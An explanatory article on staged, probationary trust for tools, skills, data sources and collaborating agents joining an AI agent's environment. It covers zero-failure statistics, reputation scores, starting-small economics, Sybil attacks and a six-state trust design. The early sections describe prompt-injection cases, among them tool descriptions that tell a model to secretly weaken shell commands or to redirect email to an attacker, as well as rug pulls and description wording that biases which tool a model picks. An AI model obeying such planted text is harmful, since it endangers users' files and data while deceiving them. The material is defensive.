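# Probationary trust for new components in an AI agent's environment

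## What joins an agent's environment and what probation means

Probationary trust means giving a new piece of software little access at first and widening that access as evidence about its behaviour comes in. Here, that software joins the environment of an AI agent, a program in which a language model carries out a task over many steps by reading files, querying databases, sending messages or running code. *SoK* (Shi, Du and colleagues, 2025), a survey of research on agent security, describes such an agent as a loop. The agent takes in information, forms a plan and issues actions. The surrounding software permits or refuses each action, and the results come back as new information for the next round.

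Strangers supply much of what the agent meets in that loop. The Model Context Protocol (MCP) is the common standard for connecting agents to outside software, and its developer kits had passed 400 million downloads a month by July 2026, according to Anthropic's *Bringing MCP 2026-07-28 to Claude* (2026). Neither MCP nor the big marketplaces for instruction packages require anyone to review a component before publication. *Towards Secure Agent Skills* (Li, Wu and colleagues, 2026) contrasts this with the plugins that OpenAI offered for ChatGPT in 2023 and 2024. Every plugin had to pass automated and human checks before it entered the store, its code ran only on the provider's machines, and users switched it on one conversation at a time. Few developers adopted plugins, and OpenAI closed the scheme in April 2024. Its successors have spread much further and leave the checking to whoever installs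 the component.

### Four kinds of component

A component is anything that joins the agent's environment from outside, and most components are tools, skills, data sources or other agents.

A tool is a function the agent can call, such as one that fetches the weather or queries a database. An MCP server is a program that offers tools through MCP. Some servers run on the user's computer with the user's access to files. For each tool, the server sends a tool definition, which contains a name, a description and the format of the inputs. A tool therefore comes with code somebody else wrote and text the agent's model will read.

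A skill is a folder of written instructions, sometimes with scripts, that the agent loads and follows. Li and colleagues describe how it loads. At start-up, the name and description of every installed skill go into the system prompt, the standing instructions that come before any request. When the model judges a skill relevant, it reads the full instructions. If those call for a script, the agent runs it, and only the output, not the source code, enters the model's context (the text the model processes). The damage a bad script could do depends on the product. The same skill runs inside a sandbox on Anthropic's programming interface, but in Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, it runs with the user's full local privileges unless the user turns on isolation. A skill can also have effects where nobody invokes it, because many agents read standing guidance from files in the working directory,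 and a skill that can write to disk can edit those files.

Data sources such as mailboxes and document folders can influence what an agent does, even though they issue no instructions themselves, because the model reads retrieved text in the same stream as its instructions. As Shen, Toyoda and Leung (2026) point out in *MCP-38*, their catalogue of threats to MCP systems, the model cannot reliably tell the two apart. The programmer Simon Willison gives the example of an agent connected to WhatsApp. Even if nobody has installed anything malicious, anyone able to message the user can send a message asking the agent to forward the user's other chats to a stranger's number.

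Much like tools, collaborating agents publish a description of their functions, which one protocol calls an agent card. One agent hands another a subtask and takes the answer as information. Shi and colleagues warn that a faulty or hostile answer can then cascade, so a new collaborator may influence agents it has no contact with.

### One connection to an MCP server

Suppose a company runs a finance agent that reads mail, keeps the ledger and prepares payments, and wants to add an invoice-lookup server that an outside firm operates. The application that contains the model is the host, and the part of it that manages the connection to this server is the client. Under the current specification, Model Context Protocol's *Tools* (2026), a connection runs roughly as follows.

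1. The client sends the server a `tools/list` request. The server replies with its definitions, perhaps a single tool for finding an invoice by supplier and date, and with a period for which the client may reuse the list (five minutes in the specification's own example).
2. The host places the definitions in the model's context, next to the user's request and the definitions from every other server.
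3. A person approves the server, the tool or the individual call.
4. The model picks a tool and fills in the inputs, and the client sends them in a `tools/call` request. The server runs the function, and its result enters the context, where it can shape the model's next choice.

Older descriptions of the Model Context Protocol begin with a handshake that opens a session. The July 2026 revision removed both the handshake and the session, and each request is now self-contained, according to the project's announcement (Model Context Protocol, 2026).

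Products differ most over the third step, approval, and human review is often a setting that somebody has to turn on. The specification recommends that a human be able to deny calls but does not require it. According to Anthropic's documentation, Claude Code does not connect to a server listed in a project's shared configuration file until the user approves it, so the user decides before the client fetches any definitions. Microsoft's *Secure development with AI in VS Code* warns that the editor can start such a server without a separate prompt once the user has marked the whole project as trusted. OpenClaw's *CLI commands* describes a default setting under which tool calls raise no prompt at all. Anthropic explains that interactive sessions in recent versions of Claude Code start in a mode where a classifier, a second model, reviews actions in the user's place.

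### Text that steers the agent before any call

Tool definitions reach the model before it calls any tool, and the model may treat them as instructions. The security company Trail of Bits tested this in *Jumping the line* (2025) with a tool description that told the model to alter every shell command it produced in a way that weakened the protection of the user's files, and not to mention the change. Claude Desktop and the other clients tested complied while using other servers' tools. A permission prompt on the new tool would never have appeared, because the model never called it. In a demonstration from the same month, lbeurerkellner (2025) used text in an unrelated tool's description to make an agent send all its email to an attacker, though the user had named a different recipient.

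An honest supplier can also bias a model's choice of tools through the wording of a description. In *Gaming Tool Preferences in Agentic LLMs*, Faghih, Wang and colleagues (2025) gave models pairs of functionally identical tools and edited the description of one. They ran each of 258 test queries with the tools in both orders, since models favour whichever tool comes first. One edit added a sentence calling the tool the most effective for its purpose and asking the model to use it whenever possible. GPT-4.1 then used the edited tool correctly in 78.3% of cases and the original in 10.5%, a ratio of more than seven to one. Qwen2.5-7B, a much smaller model, showed nearly the same ratio, and a combination of edits raised the ratio above eleven to one for both models. A new tool could take most of an established tool's work this way on its first day, before it has any track record.

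Those models are old, and the exact ratios have probably changed. *Which Metadata Matters for LLM Tool Selection in MCP?* (2026) starts from this effect and also examines the format of a tool's inputs. Greater capability doesn't clearly protect against malicious definitions either. *Weighing the Envelope* (2026) summarises a benchmark of 1,348 malicious cases built on 45 real MCP servers, and reports that the 20 agent setups tested generally failed and that more capable models were often easier to exploit.

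Some clients now show the model less text at the start of a session. Claude Code first loads only tool names and each server's general instructions, then fetches a tool's full definition when the model searches for it. The model still sees text written by the supplier from the start, because the instructions can run to 4,096 characters.

### Trust on first use

The usual default is trust on first use, where the user approves a component once and it keeps its access. Skills are the clearest case. Li and colleagues write *D* for the set of actions that a skill declares in its description and optional fields, and *A* for the set of all actions available to the agent. The user consents to *D*, plus whatever else they happened to read, but the skill receives *A*. Li and colleagues call the difference the consent gap. The approval carries over to every later session and covers both reversible and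 irreversible actions. It is also tied to the skill's identity, so it still applies if someone later rewrites the skill's instructions.

Security engineers often use the same phrase in a stricter sense. Trail of Bits recommends recording what a server offered at first contact, which is a form of pinning, and alerting someone when a new tool appears or a description changes. The company later built this into a wrapper that sits between client and server, described in *We built the security layer MCP always needed* (2025). By Willison's account, some clients in 2025 showed the user a tool's description at the start but gave no notice when it later changed. These clients trusted the tool after first contact without keeping such a record.

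### The gap between check and use

A component can change after first-contact vetting. Schneider writes in *Why MCP security is different* that the operator of a remote server can rewrite its descriptions at any time, whereas a server on the user's own machine changes only when the user installs an update. The user could check the server again at each update, though Schneider thinks few people do. MCP treats changes to tool lists as normal. A server can notify the client that its list has changed, and Claude Code then fetches the new list mid-session. The operator could also change the code behind the tools without changing their definitions, and comparing definitions would not detect this. A malicious change after approval is called a rug pull, and attackers have already used it against real users.

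A component can also stay unchanged while the data passing through it become harmful. The invoice server might return safe results for a year and then return an invoice in which a supplier has typed an instruction to the agent. Microsoft's guide says more generally that connecting a server does not establish that every result from it is safe.

The agent's own state also changes. In an example from Shi and colleagues, an agent with permission to read email may use it to summarise meeting notes or to search for password-reset links, depending on what it has just read. They also prove that no program can decide, for every possible agent, whether that agent will stay within a fixed set of permissions. Their proof constructs an agent that simulates an arbitrary computation and performs a forbidden deletion only if the computation halts. A perfect checker would therefore solve the halting problem,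 which is impossible. The proof rules out a checker that is right about every agent, but not one that sometimes answers "unsure", and it does not apply to a host that simply withholds the power to delete. Probation relies on withholding powers in this way. When nobody can reliably predict what a component will lead the agent to do, the host can still limit the consequences of a wrong prediction.

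### What a probation scheme can vary

Isolation determines what a component can reach. Anthropic's Claude Code documentation distinguishes this from permission, explaining that permission modes determine whether the agent asks before acting, while a sandbox determines what the action can touch once it runs. Quarantine is the strictest form of isolation, with no real data and no real actions. Products often isolate less than the word suggests. For example, the sandbox in Microsoft's guide covers some processes but not every tool, and it allows outbound network traffic by default.

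Permissions settle what the component may do with the things it reaches. An MCP server may vary its tool list according to the credentials that accompany a request, so a company that issues a read-only credential can keep writing tools off the list altogether. A server can also label a tool "read-only" itself, but Model Context Protocol tells clients to distrust such labels unless they come from a trusted server, and a newcomer is not one yet. For the size of the grant, Shi and colleagues propose a ratio:

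trust in the agent's information and plan ÷ risk of the action ≥ a safety threshold

The action runs if the ratio is above a high threshold, a person decides if it falls in a middle band, and the host refuses if it is lower. A new component has a small numerator, so the company can only keep the denominator small.

A scheme also has to specify what evidence earns a component wider access. This might be a code inspection, a number of calls without incident, a period of time, a reviewer's judgement or a reputation earned with other users. Someone must also decide whether an approval lasts for one call, for one session, until the component changes, or indefinitely. The labels for these durations can mislead. In VS Code, an approval for "this session" survives closing the window and applies again when the user resumes the session. Microsoft advises one-time approval for anyone who is unsure.

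The invoice-lookup server could pass through four stages on these terms. In the first, it receives *test data only*, made-up invoices from made-up suppliers. The company should run this stage in a separate copy of the finance agent that has no working payment tool, because the server's definitions enter the model's context as soon as the server connects and could influence how the agent uses its other tools, even if the invoices are fake.

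The next stage is *read-only* access, in which the server looks up real invoices with a credential that cannot change them. The outside firm still learns which suppliers the company asks about. A hostile result could also cause the agent to misuse the ledger or the payment tool, because restricting the server's credential does not limit the agent's own powers.

In the third stage, the server makes *writes with approval*. It can mark an invoice as disputed or correct a supplier's bank details, but a clerk must confirm each change. The protection depends on how carefully the clerk still checks requests after seeing dozens in an afternoon.

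The last stage is *free use*, with no prompt for individual calls. Trust on first use would have put the server at this stage on its first day. The company can still attach conditions, such as returning the server to read-only if any definition changes, or ending the approval after six months. Published designs for staged access differ on what should trigger each move up or down.

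## What a record of good behaviour can prove

The simplest rule is to widen a component's access after a set number of uses without a failure. If the invoice-lookup server answers a thousand requests without a failure, the company has learned something about the server, but how much depends on whether failures would be accidental or deliberate.

### Counting clean uses

Suppose first that failures are accidents, and that each use carries the same risk p, independently of every other use. The chance of n clean uses in a row is then (1 − p)ⁿ. The company can ask how high p would have to be before such a run became a surprise, in the sense of happening less than one time in twenty:

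(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, which gives p ≈ 3/n

After n clean uses, the 95% upper bound on the failure rate is about 3/n, which statisticians call the rule of three. The 3 comes from the natural logarithm of 0.05, which is almost exactly −3. In *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995) recommend the rule, for n above 30, to surgeons who have not yet had a disastrous complication with a procedure. At 20 clean uses, the rule gives 15%, while the exact bound is 13.9%.

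Rare failures take a long time to rule out. To support a failure rate of at most 1 in 10,000, the company needs about 30,000 uses without a failure, which takes 600 days at 50 lookups a day. A clean first week only supports a failure rate of at most about 0.9%. A single failure raises the requirement to roughly 47,000 uses, or two years and seven months. A rate of 1 in 10,000 still allows a failure every 200 days on average, so it isn't an especially demanding standard.

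A registry could shorten the wait by pooling records. Six hundred companies each making 50 lookups a day would reach 30,000 uses in a day. But they would have to run the same version of the server for similar work and report failures reliably.

According to O'Reilly's *Case Summary*, a page from a business statistics textbook, the rule's interval requires independent events with a constant probability. Components can violate these conditions without any malice. Thirty thousand lookups of the same supplier mostly repeat one test. An update may change the failure rate, in which case the count should start again. The company also has to notice failures. If it catches only half of them, the bound doubles to 6/n, and the 600 days become 1,200.

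The bound is deliberately pessimistic, and *Estimating Risk when Zero Events have been Observed* points out that the pessimism accumulates when several bounds are combined. Suppose the finance agent uses ten components in every task and has completed 300 tasks without a failure. Each component gets a bound of 1%, and adding these suggests that up to 10% of tasks could fail. Calculating the bound for the whole chain directly from the 300 completed tasks gives 1%.

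*The Role of Informative Priors in Zero Numerator Problems* makes the related point that cautious upper bounds can backfire when used in later decisions. It recommends starting from an explicit estimate based on whatever else is known. For a component, that might include the supplier's history with other products or the results of a code inspection.

### A score that moves with each use

Reputation systems usually need a number that can go down as well as up. Jøsang and Ismail (2002), in *The Beta Reputation System*, derive one from the same kind of statistics. They treat the unknown success rate as a quantity with a probability distribution, which begins flat between 0 and 1 and narrows as reports come in. The average of that distribution is the score:

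score = (good + 1) ÷ (good + bad + 2)

A component with no history scores 0.5. Seven good reports and one bad one give 8/10, or 0.8. Twenty clean uses give 21/22, or about 0.955.

It is easy to read too much into that last figure. The distribution it comes from still leaves a 5% chance that the failure rate is above 13%, close to the bound from the rule of three. The average also depends on the starting assumption. With the flat start, the expected failure rate after 20 clean uses is 1/22, or 4.5%. The Jeffreys prior, another standard "uninformative" starting point, gives 2.4% for the same record. The difference hardly matters in absolute terms after thousands of uses, but a company deciding on a new component after 20 would be relying heavily on a choice somebody made when configuring the score.

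Jøsang and Ismail let a report count for more or less than one use. Weighting reports by the value of the transaction keeps trivial successes from dominating the score. If a lookup counts for a tenth as much as a payment, 20 clean lookups add up to two good reports and a score of 0.75, which seems a fairer basis for deciding whether to trust a component with payments.

Old reports may also describe a component that has since changed. Jøsang and Ismail therefore add a forgetting factor, a number between 0 and 1 by which the system multiplies the existing totals before adding each new report. With a factor of 0.9, the latest report counts as 1, the one before it as 0.9, the one before that as 0.81, and so on. These weights never add up to more than 10, however many reports there are.

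A component with a forgetting factor of 0.9 can hold at most ten observations' worth of evidence, so its score can't rise above 11/12, or 0.917. In exchange, the score reacts quickly. Starting from the cap, seven failures in a row take it below one half. Without forgetting, a component with 1,000 clean uses would have to fail 1,001 times in a row to fall that far. A factor close enough to 1 to retain 30,000 observations would make the score almost as slow to react as it is without forgetting, and it would take more than 20,000 consecutive failures to bring it from its cap to below one half.

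A company can avoid part of this trade-off by not relying on the score alone. If the server alters an invoice without permission, the company can cut its access at once, whatever its average score. Forgetting is more useful for detecting gradual decline, such as a server that returns slightly more wrong matches every month.

All of these calculations treat the component as something like a coin with an unknown bias. ElSalamouny and colleagues (2009) describe the Beta model as static because it represents each party's behaviour by one probability that never changes. The forgetting factor allows that probability to drift, but it does not account for a supplier who knows about the score and decides when to fail.

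### A newcomer who can wait

Jøsang and Ismail describe a case of this. Three men tried to sell a fake painting on eBay for $135,805, and the sale fell through only because the buyer became suspicious shortly before paying. Two of the men had good ratings, which they had gained partly by praising one another and partly through honest sales, so much of the record was accurate.

An accurate record of good behaviour can still mislead. Suppose 1 in 100 new servers comes from an attacker, and every attacker behaves well until probation ends. All the servers pass, so attackers still make up 1 in 100 of those with full access, whether probation lasts six days or 600. If half of the attackers strike early and the company catches them, the share falls to about 1 in 200. Probation therefore screens out impatient or careless attackers, and its length matters only if it changes how many attackers fall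 into that group. One malicious server behaved well for just three calls, so even a short trial could have exposed it if someone had been watching for the change.

Economists have studied this problem since *A Theory of Credibility* (Sobel, 1985), which models a person deciding whether to trust someone with unknown motives. In Sobel's models, people can show that they are reliable only through their actions, so they benefit from building a reputation through useful service, and sometimes from betraying the trust they have earned. In one model, a lender chooses the size of each loan, and a borrower who may be a friend or an enemy decides whether to default. In equilibrium (where neither side gains by changing its plan alone), the loans grow over time.

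### Starting small

Joel Watson developed the idea of growing stakes in papers from 1999 and 2002. *Starting small in project choice* (Hua and Watson, 2022) has the version that is easiest to apply to components. Its model has a company (the principal) and a supplier (the agent). In each period the company chooses a level of stakes between 0 and 1, and the supplier then cooperates or betrays. If the supplier cooperates, both sides gain in proportion to the stakes. If it betrays, the relationship ends, the supplier gains x times the stakes, and the company loses c times the stakes. Only the supplier knows x.

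In this model, a supplier is trustworthy if continued honest dealing is worth more to it than betrayal. In one numerical example, each period of cooperation at full stakes earns the supplier 1, and a payoff one period later is worth about 90% as much. Cooperating forever is then worth about 10.5, so a supplier that could gain 8 from betrayal has reason to stay honest, while one that could gain 30 will eventually betray.

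The answer depends on how fast the stakes rise. A supplier who plans to betray can do it now, or can cooperate once more and betray at the next, higher level. Hua and Watson's condition for being indifferent between the two is

stakes next period ÷ stakes now = (x − 1) ÷ 0.905x

In the example, the suppliers who will eventually betray have gains between about 11.5 and 30. A supplier at the top of that range prefers to betray now only if the stakes are about to rise by less than 6.8%, and otherwise waits. For a supplier at the bottom, the threshold is 0.9%.

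Hua and Watson construct two equilibria with the same set of suppliers, one in which every bad supplier betrays in the first period and another in which none betrays until the stakes reach their maximum in period 30. If the company loses more from a betrayal than any supplier could gain, it does best when all the bad suppliers betray at the start.

If all the bad suppliers reveal themselves in period 1, only honest ones remain, and the company would like to jump straight to full stakes. But a bad supplier who foresees the jump will behave well in period 1 and wait for it. The slow schedule therefore screens suppliers only if they believe the company will keep to it. Watson's *Starting Small and Commitment* (2002) finds that good and bad partners separate quickly in the best equilibria, in contrast to the outcome in the 1999 paper, where the partners can renegotiate as they go. A probation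 period that a manager can waive for a promising supplier is open to renegotiation in roughly this way, and a rule built into the host software is harder to waive.

Hua and Watson also look for equilibria in which the company is never tempted to change the schedule. In these equilibria, the stakes start low and rise gradually to the maximum, and some cooperation with honest suppliers is possible however rare they are. The result depends on intermediate levels of access, because a company that could choose only between no access and full access would have to refuse everyone if honest suppliers were rare enough. This is probably the best theoretical argument for graduated permissions over a single approval.

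The argument is weaker for a scheme with only a few big steps. In the example, a 7% increase in the stakes would be enough to persuade every bad supplier to wait, but moving the invoice server from read-only access to writing supplier bank details multiplies the stakes many times over. The model also assumes that the company notices betrayal immediately. A server that quietly copied invoices could betray the company every day and keep its clean record.

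Starting small has a different purpose in a related model. *Starting small to communicate* (Atakan, Koçkesen and Kubilay, 2020) studies an adviser who passes information to a decision-maker who may have a hidden bias. The larger the possible bias, the smaller the first stakes should be and the faster they should grow. A biased decision-maker then often acts as an unbiased one would, to keep receiving good information for the big decisions later. The adviser prefers this to exposing the bias at the start, because the relationship is useful while it lasts. By the same reasoning, a company might get two years of good service from a supplier who would rob it if given the chance, as long as the large stakes are always still to come. In the model, however, the relationship has a last period, and the stakes grow towards it.

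Laboratory experiments suggest that people understand the basic idea. In *Starting Small*, Andreoni, Kuhn and Samuelson (2016) had participants play two rounds of a prisoner's dilemma, a game in which each player does better by defecting but both do better if both cooperate. The players could choose how to divide the stakes between the rounds. Hua and Watson report that the players used small first rounds to reach cooperation. They also cite an experiment by Kartal, Müller and Tremewan, in which people who could raise the stakes in steps built trust even under severe uncertainty about their partners. The participants were playing against other volunteers for modest sums, and an attacker who has planned a theft from the beginning is a harder case.

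### When a longer probation deters an attacker

An attacker will accept probation if full access yields more than it costs to obtain. Suppose that running an honest server for 60 days costs the attacker 12 units in hosting, development and the effort of looking respectable, and that full access to the company then yields 100. The attacker gains 88 units overall, so it is worth waiting out the probation.

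The company can lengthen the probation or reduce what full access is worth. At 0.2 units a day, the attacker's cost exceeds the yield after 500 days. Or the company can keep probation at 60 days and cap the yield at 10 units, for example with a low daily payment limit that the server cannot raise. The attacker then loses 2 units by attacking. The table shows these cases and three others.

| Probation and access | Attacker's cost | Yield | Attacker's net gain |
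|---|---|---|---|
| 60 days, no cap | 12 | 100 | 88 |
| 600 days, no cap | 120 | 100 | −20 |
| 60 days, yield capped at 10 | 12 | 10 | −2 |
| 60 days, capped at 10 in each of 50 companies | 12 | 500 | 488 |
| 600 days, no cap, upkeep of 0.01 a day | 6 | 100 | 94 |
| 60 days, capped at 10, upkeep of 0.01 a day | 0.6 | 10 | 9.4 |

A long probation works in the second row because each day costs the attacker money. In the fifth row, the server runs almost unattended, so no probation that a business would tolerate is long enough. The owner might even make a profit while waiting, if the server charges for its honest lookups.

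The cap deters the attacker in the third row, but it doesn't always. A single good record may give an attacker access to many companies at once, as in the fourth row, and each company's cap then protects that company without deterring the attacker. In the last row the attack is profitable despite the cap, but the company still limits the attacker's take to 10, without having to estimate the attacker's costs correctly. If a company relies on the 600-day probation instead and misjudges those costs, it faces the full loss.

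Long probation can also drive away honest suppliers while attackers stay. For example, an honest firm might expect to earn 50 from the company over the whole relationship, while an attacker expects to steal 200. If probation costs each of them 120, the honest firm gives up, but the attacker still makes a profit of 80. Long probation is a safe deterrent only where honest business is worth more than theft, and capping how much an attacker can steal is one way to bring that about.

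### Cheap pseudonyms

The analysis so far assumes that the attacker has only one identity to lose, but on many registries creating another requires no more than an email address. In *The Social Cost of Cheap Pseudonyms*, Friedman and Resnick (2001) ask how much cooperation survives when anyone can abandon a bad reputation and return under a new name.

In their model, a large population plays a prisoner's dilemma with random partners in every period. Two cooperators earn 1 each, and two defectors earn nothing. A defector who meets a cooperator earns 2, and the cooperator loses 1. Each period, a fixed fraction α of the players leaves and an equal number of newcomers replaces them. Everyone can see the full history of every name.

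If names are permanent, a simple rule keeps almost everyone honest: cooperate with newcomers, and defect against anyone who misbehaved last time. The rule fails if players can change names freely, because a cheater can return as a newcomer. Friedman and Resnick consider a harsher rule under which everybody permanently stops cooperating after a single defection. This works in theory, but if there are any malicious players, or even occasional mistakes, it ends cooperation for the whole population.

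What does survive is a convention they call paying your dues. Newcomers cooperate with established players, who defect against them some of the time. With a turnover of 10% per period, a newcomer who meets a veteran should expect this treatment in about 58% of cases. The dues make a used name with a good history worth more than a fresh one, so that cheating and starting again no longer pays. Average payoffs come to

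1 − α ÷ (2 − α)

which is about 0.95 at 10% turnover, against 1 with permanent names. Friedman and Resnick prove that no other equilibrium does significantly better in a large population where players sometimes make mistakes. Veterans must on average do better than newcomers, by enough to discourage anyone from cheating and returning, and the cheapest way to create that gap is to move value from newcomers to veterans. Genuine newcomers have done nothing wrong, but they pay because nobody can tell them from returning cheats.

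A loss of 5% is modest, but the figure doesn't carry over to software components. Small dues are enough to prevent cheating in the model because cheating gains a player only 1 unit, about as much as an ordinary period of cooperation. They would not discourage someone who expects to steal a hundred times that and then disappear.

The proof does contain a hint about what form dues should take. When an established trader makes a newcomer send the goods first, or pay more, the trader gains at least part of what the newcomer loses. Friedman and Resnick note that slow-start schemes, where newcomers play for low stakes until they have a reputation, are less efficient because nobody gains what the newcomers lose. Probation for components is mostly a slow start. While the invoice server handles made-up invoices, the supplier earns little and the company gets no real lookups. A supplier that offered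 the first six months free would be paying dues that the company could use, although the discount would not limit the damage from an attack.

A good record is also less reliable when the owner plans to leave. In Friedman and Resnick's model, players do not know in advance when they will leave, but a developer who has decided to abandon a project does know, and has little left to lose by cheating. They cite work by the economist Steven Tadelis in which the chance to sell a good name on leaving keeps its owner honest to the end. That chance helps a company that relies on the record, because it gives the old owner a reason to behave well, but after a sale a stranger has full access without having served any probation.

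### One party posing as many

When identities are free, an attacker can also use many of them at once. *The Sybil Attack* (Douceur, 2002) analyses this problem in peer-to-peer networks, where computers belonging to strangers store files or run tasks for one another. Such networks protect themselves by giving the same job to several participants, but this fails if one attacker is secretly posing as all of them.

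Twenty fake accounts that each report one good use give a new server a reputation score of 0.955, the same as 20 satisfied customers would. Jøsang and Ismail assume that participants are authenticated and cannot change identity, so their formula alone has no defence against this.

Douceur asks whether participants could detect the fake accounts without a central authority, and proves four results showing how hard this is. The only direct evidence that two accounts belong to different parties is that together they can do something a single party couldn't, such as solve two demanding puzzles within a time limit. Because the weakest honest participant must be able to pass the test, an attacker with 50 times that participant's computing power can pass as 50 participants. The tests also have to run simultaneously. Otherwise the attacker can solve the puzzles one after another, each under a different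 name, and pass as any number of participants.

Letting accepted participants vouch for new ones makes the problem worse. If admission requires q participants to vouch, then q colluding participants can admit any number of invented ones. When honest participants coordinate poorly, even one weak attacker can gain multiple identities by approaching separate groups of them under different names. With 1,000 honest participants and ten required to vouch, that attacker can obtain 100 identities, because each group of ten honestly confirms a different one.

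These results concern systems without an authority that ties accounts to real parties. A commercial registry or a company's own purchasing department could be such an authority. Douceur observes that many systems rely on one implicitly, for example by treating internet addresses as identities, and that they can lose their protection when somebody changes how the addresses are allocated. A registry that accepts any email address has a central operator but does little to tie accounts to real parties. Download counts and star ratings from such accounts may be poor evidence of how many people have used a component.

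### Fees, verified identity and vouching

An entry fee makes each new identity cost something. In the earlier example, a fee of 5 raises the attacker's cost from 12 to 17, which won't deter an attack that yields 100. The fee would have to exceed 88. A fee of 5 does more against fake reviewers, since a hundred of them would cost 500.

The burden of an entry fee on honest newcomers depends on how much money they have. Friedman and Resnick show this with a model in which wealthy players feel the loss of a given sum a hundred times less than poorer ones. At 10% turnover, a player can expect to gain about 10 from a lifetime of cooperation, so poorer players will not pay more than that to enter. The fee must be about 111 to stop wealthy players from cheating and re-entering, which excludes the poorer players altogether. Many components come from hobbyists who give them away and would never earn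 back even a small fee.

Sharing the fees among existing participants would return the money on average, but not to people who stay only briefly. A refundable bond costs honest suppliers less, because they lose only the use of the money while the registry holds it. But somebody then has to decide when a supplier has behaved badly enough to forfeit the bond, and whether a harmful update was an attack or a mistake.

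Verified identity addresses the problem more directly, because a bad record then stays with its owner. In Friedman and Resnick's model, permanent names remove the need to mistreat newcomers. They also argue that permanent identities can stay private. Under their proposal, an intermediary checks who someone is and issues one pseudonym per person for each community, using a digital signature that hides from the intermediary which pseudonym it has signed. People may still use throwaway names, but others will treat those names with suspicion. Ford and Strauss (2008) likewise blame disposable identities rather than anonymity for bad behaviour online, and propose handing out one pseudonym per person at in-person events.

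An identity check requires little more than paperwork from an honest supplier with a registered business. It is harder for a developer who has good reasons to stay unknown or lacks the documents that the registry accepts. Allowing each person one pseudonym helps developers who want to stay unknown, but not those who lack documents. A name used across every registry lets a bad record follow its owner everywhere, but it also links activities that the owner may have wanted to keep separate.

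Identity checks leave two gaps. First, attackers can use somebody else's identity, either by persuading a person to lend it or by taking over an established supplier's account, which also gives them a record they didn't have to build. Second, a permanent name deters only people who expect to need it again. An attacker who plans a single theft of 100 and can't be reached by the courts would still profit after losing a name worth 12.

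Vouching lets a newcomer borrow part of an established party's reputation. The Beta system limits this by discounting each report according to the reporter's own record. A good report from someone with no record counts for nothing, so twenty fresh accounts can no longer raise a new server's score. A good report from someone with five good reports and no bad ones counts as 0.625 of a report, and one from someone with a thousand counts almost fully. The men with the fake painting might still have raised each other's scores, because some of their sales were real and would have given weight to their praise for each other.

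Douceur's result about colluding vouchers suggests limiting how many newcomers each party can support. If a newcomer needs three vouchers and each takes 12 units to establish, an attacker spends 36 units on the set. With no limit, that set can support any number of new identities. If each voucher may support only five newcomers, the set can support five, at 7.2 units each, which is still less than the 12 units for serving probation. The registry would also need to penalise vouchers when a newcomer they supported turns out to be hostile, so that the attacker loses the three established accounts after the first theft. Honest vouchers would face the same penalty for misjudging a newcomer, and would probably respond by supporting only those they know well.

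Requiring newcomers to find people who will vouch for them disadvantages those without connections. A former employee of a large software firm could find three in an afternoon, while a student who has written a better tool might not find any. A company can still benefit from the student's work if it limits the risk at first, for example by running the tool on test data and then giving it tightly capped access. The company then has little to lose if it is wrong about who the student is.

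## Designs that widen permissions in stages

The case for starting small leaves open what should count as evidence and how much each piece should change a component's access. Several designs published in 2026 set explicit rules for this, some for tools and skills and others for collaborating agents or individual pieces of outside information.

### Six trust states for tools

The most detailed rules come from mobile telephony. *Toward Standardized Cross-Vendor Agent Tool Trust Management in Autonomous Networks* (Sharma, Uttam and Kumar, 2026) considers networks in which one supplier's agents call another supplier's tools. If the second supplier notices that a tool has gone wrong, it can restrict the tool in its own systems, but the first supplier's agents keep using it because they aren't notified. The paper, by three engineers at Ericsson, proposes giving each tool a published trust state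 and notifying the tool's customers whenever that state changes. The table shows the six states and the default rules for moving between them.

| State | What the tool may do | What changes its state |
|---|---|---|
| Learning | Read, and possibly write or run actions under closer monitoring | Seven days with fewer than two anomalies lead to Trusted, more than five anomalies to Monitored, and one critical violation straight to Revoked |
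| Trusted | Everything in its remit | An anomaly with a score below 70 leads to Monitored |
| Monitored | Everything in its remit, under closer monitoring | Repeated anomalies or a policy breach lead to Restricted, if the score is below 50 and 24 hours have passed. Fourteen clean days and a score of at least 80 lead back to Trusted |
| Restricted | Read only | Further violations or an operator's decision lead to Revoked, if the score is below 20 and four hours have passed. An operator's approval and a score of at least 70 lead back to Monitored |
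| Revoked | Nothing | An operator can confirm removal, or readmit the tool to Restricted once someone has dealt with the cause |
| Deregistered | Nothing | Nothing, as this state is final |

The score starts at 100 and falls with five kinds of evidence:

score = 100 − the sum of (weight × penalty)

Each penalty ranges from 0 to 100, and the weights add up to 1. Outputs that depart from an approved baseline have a weight of 0.3, and worse network performance after the tool's changes has a weight of 0.25. Anomalies have a weight of 0.2, and their penalty decreases over time. Inconsistent answers and access outside the tool's declared scope share the remaining 0.25.

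Under these rules, the invoice-lookup server would start in Learning with a perfect score, possibly with permission to write from its first day. After a week with at most one anomaly, it would become Trusted. The server is supervised more than quarantined, so a company that wanted to start it on made-up invoices would have to add that stage itself.

Suppose a faulty update two months later makes the server return wrong amounts, starting at nine on a Monday morning. Under the penalties in Sharma and colleagues' worked example, the server loses 18 points for the wrong outputs, 10 for the resulting payment errors and 3 for an anomaly. Its score drops to 69 and it becomes Monitored, but it can still write to the ledger. If the score has fallen below 50 by nine on Tuesday, the server loses its write access. If the score then falls below 20, the server loses all access at one that afternoon, 28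 hours after it became Monitored. A recovery before either deadline cancels the pending demotion. The timers are meant to keep a sound tool from losing access because of a brief disturbance, such as planned maintenance.

The rules work less well against theft. Suppose the server changes one supplier's bank details to a thief's account. If this happens in the first week and counts as a critical violation, the server loses all access immediately. That rule no longer applies once the server is Trusted. When one action incurs several penalties, Sharma and colleagues count only the largest, so that one fault isn't punished repeatedly. The largest weight is 0.3, so a single action can lower the score by at most 30 points. A server with a score of 100 would fall to 70 and stay Trusted, because the move to Monitored requires a score below 70.

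Sharma and colleagues call their numbers illustrative and suggest a higher threshold of 85 for safety-critical services. With that threshold, the theft would make the server Monitored but leave its write access intact. An operator who needs to act quickly can change the thresholds, which overrides the timers and moves the tool through the intermediate states in one pass. This is an awkward way to stop a tool in an emergency, because the new thresholds apply to every tool under the same policy.

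The penalty also spreads to tools that depend on the faulty one, halving with each step and stopping after three. If a fault takes 18 points from the server, a payment-matching tool that relies on it loses 9, and the next tool along loses 4.5. In 200 simulated runs with known faults, this caught 91.7% of the affected tools, but 31.7% of the tools it restricted were sound. Sharma and colleagues describe these mistaken restrictions as self-correcting, but in their table of moves a restricted tool needs an operator's approval to return to Monitored and then 14 clean days to return to Trusted.

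The paper proves that a tool can make only the listed moves, that a Trusted tool must make at least three of them to reach Revoked, and that the spread of distrust always ends. These results follow from the list of moves and the limit on depth. They would hold even if the scores were random, so they don't establish whether the scores track real danger.

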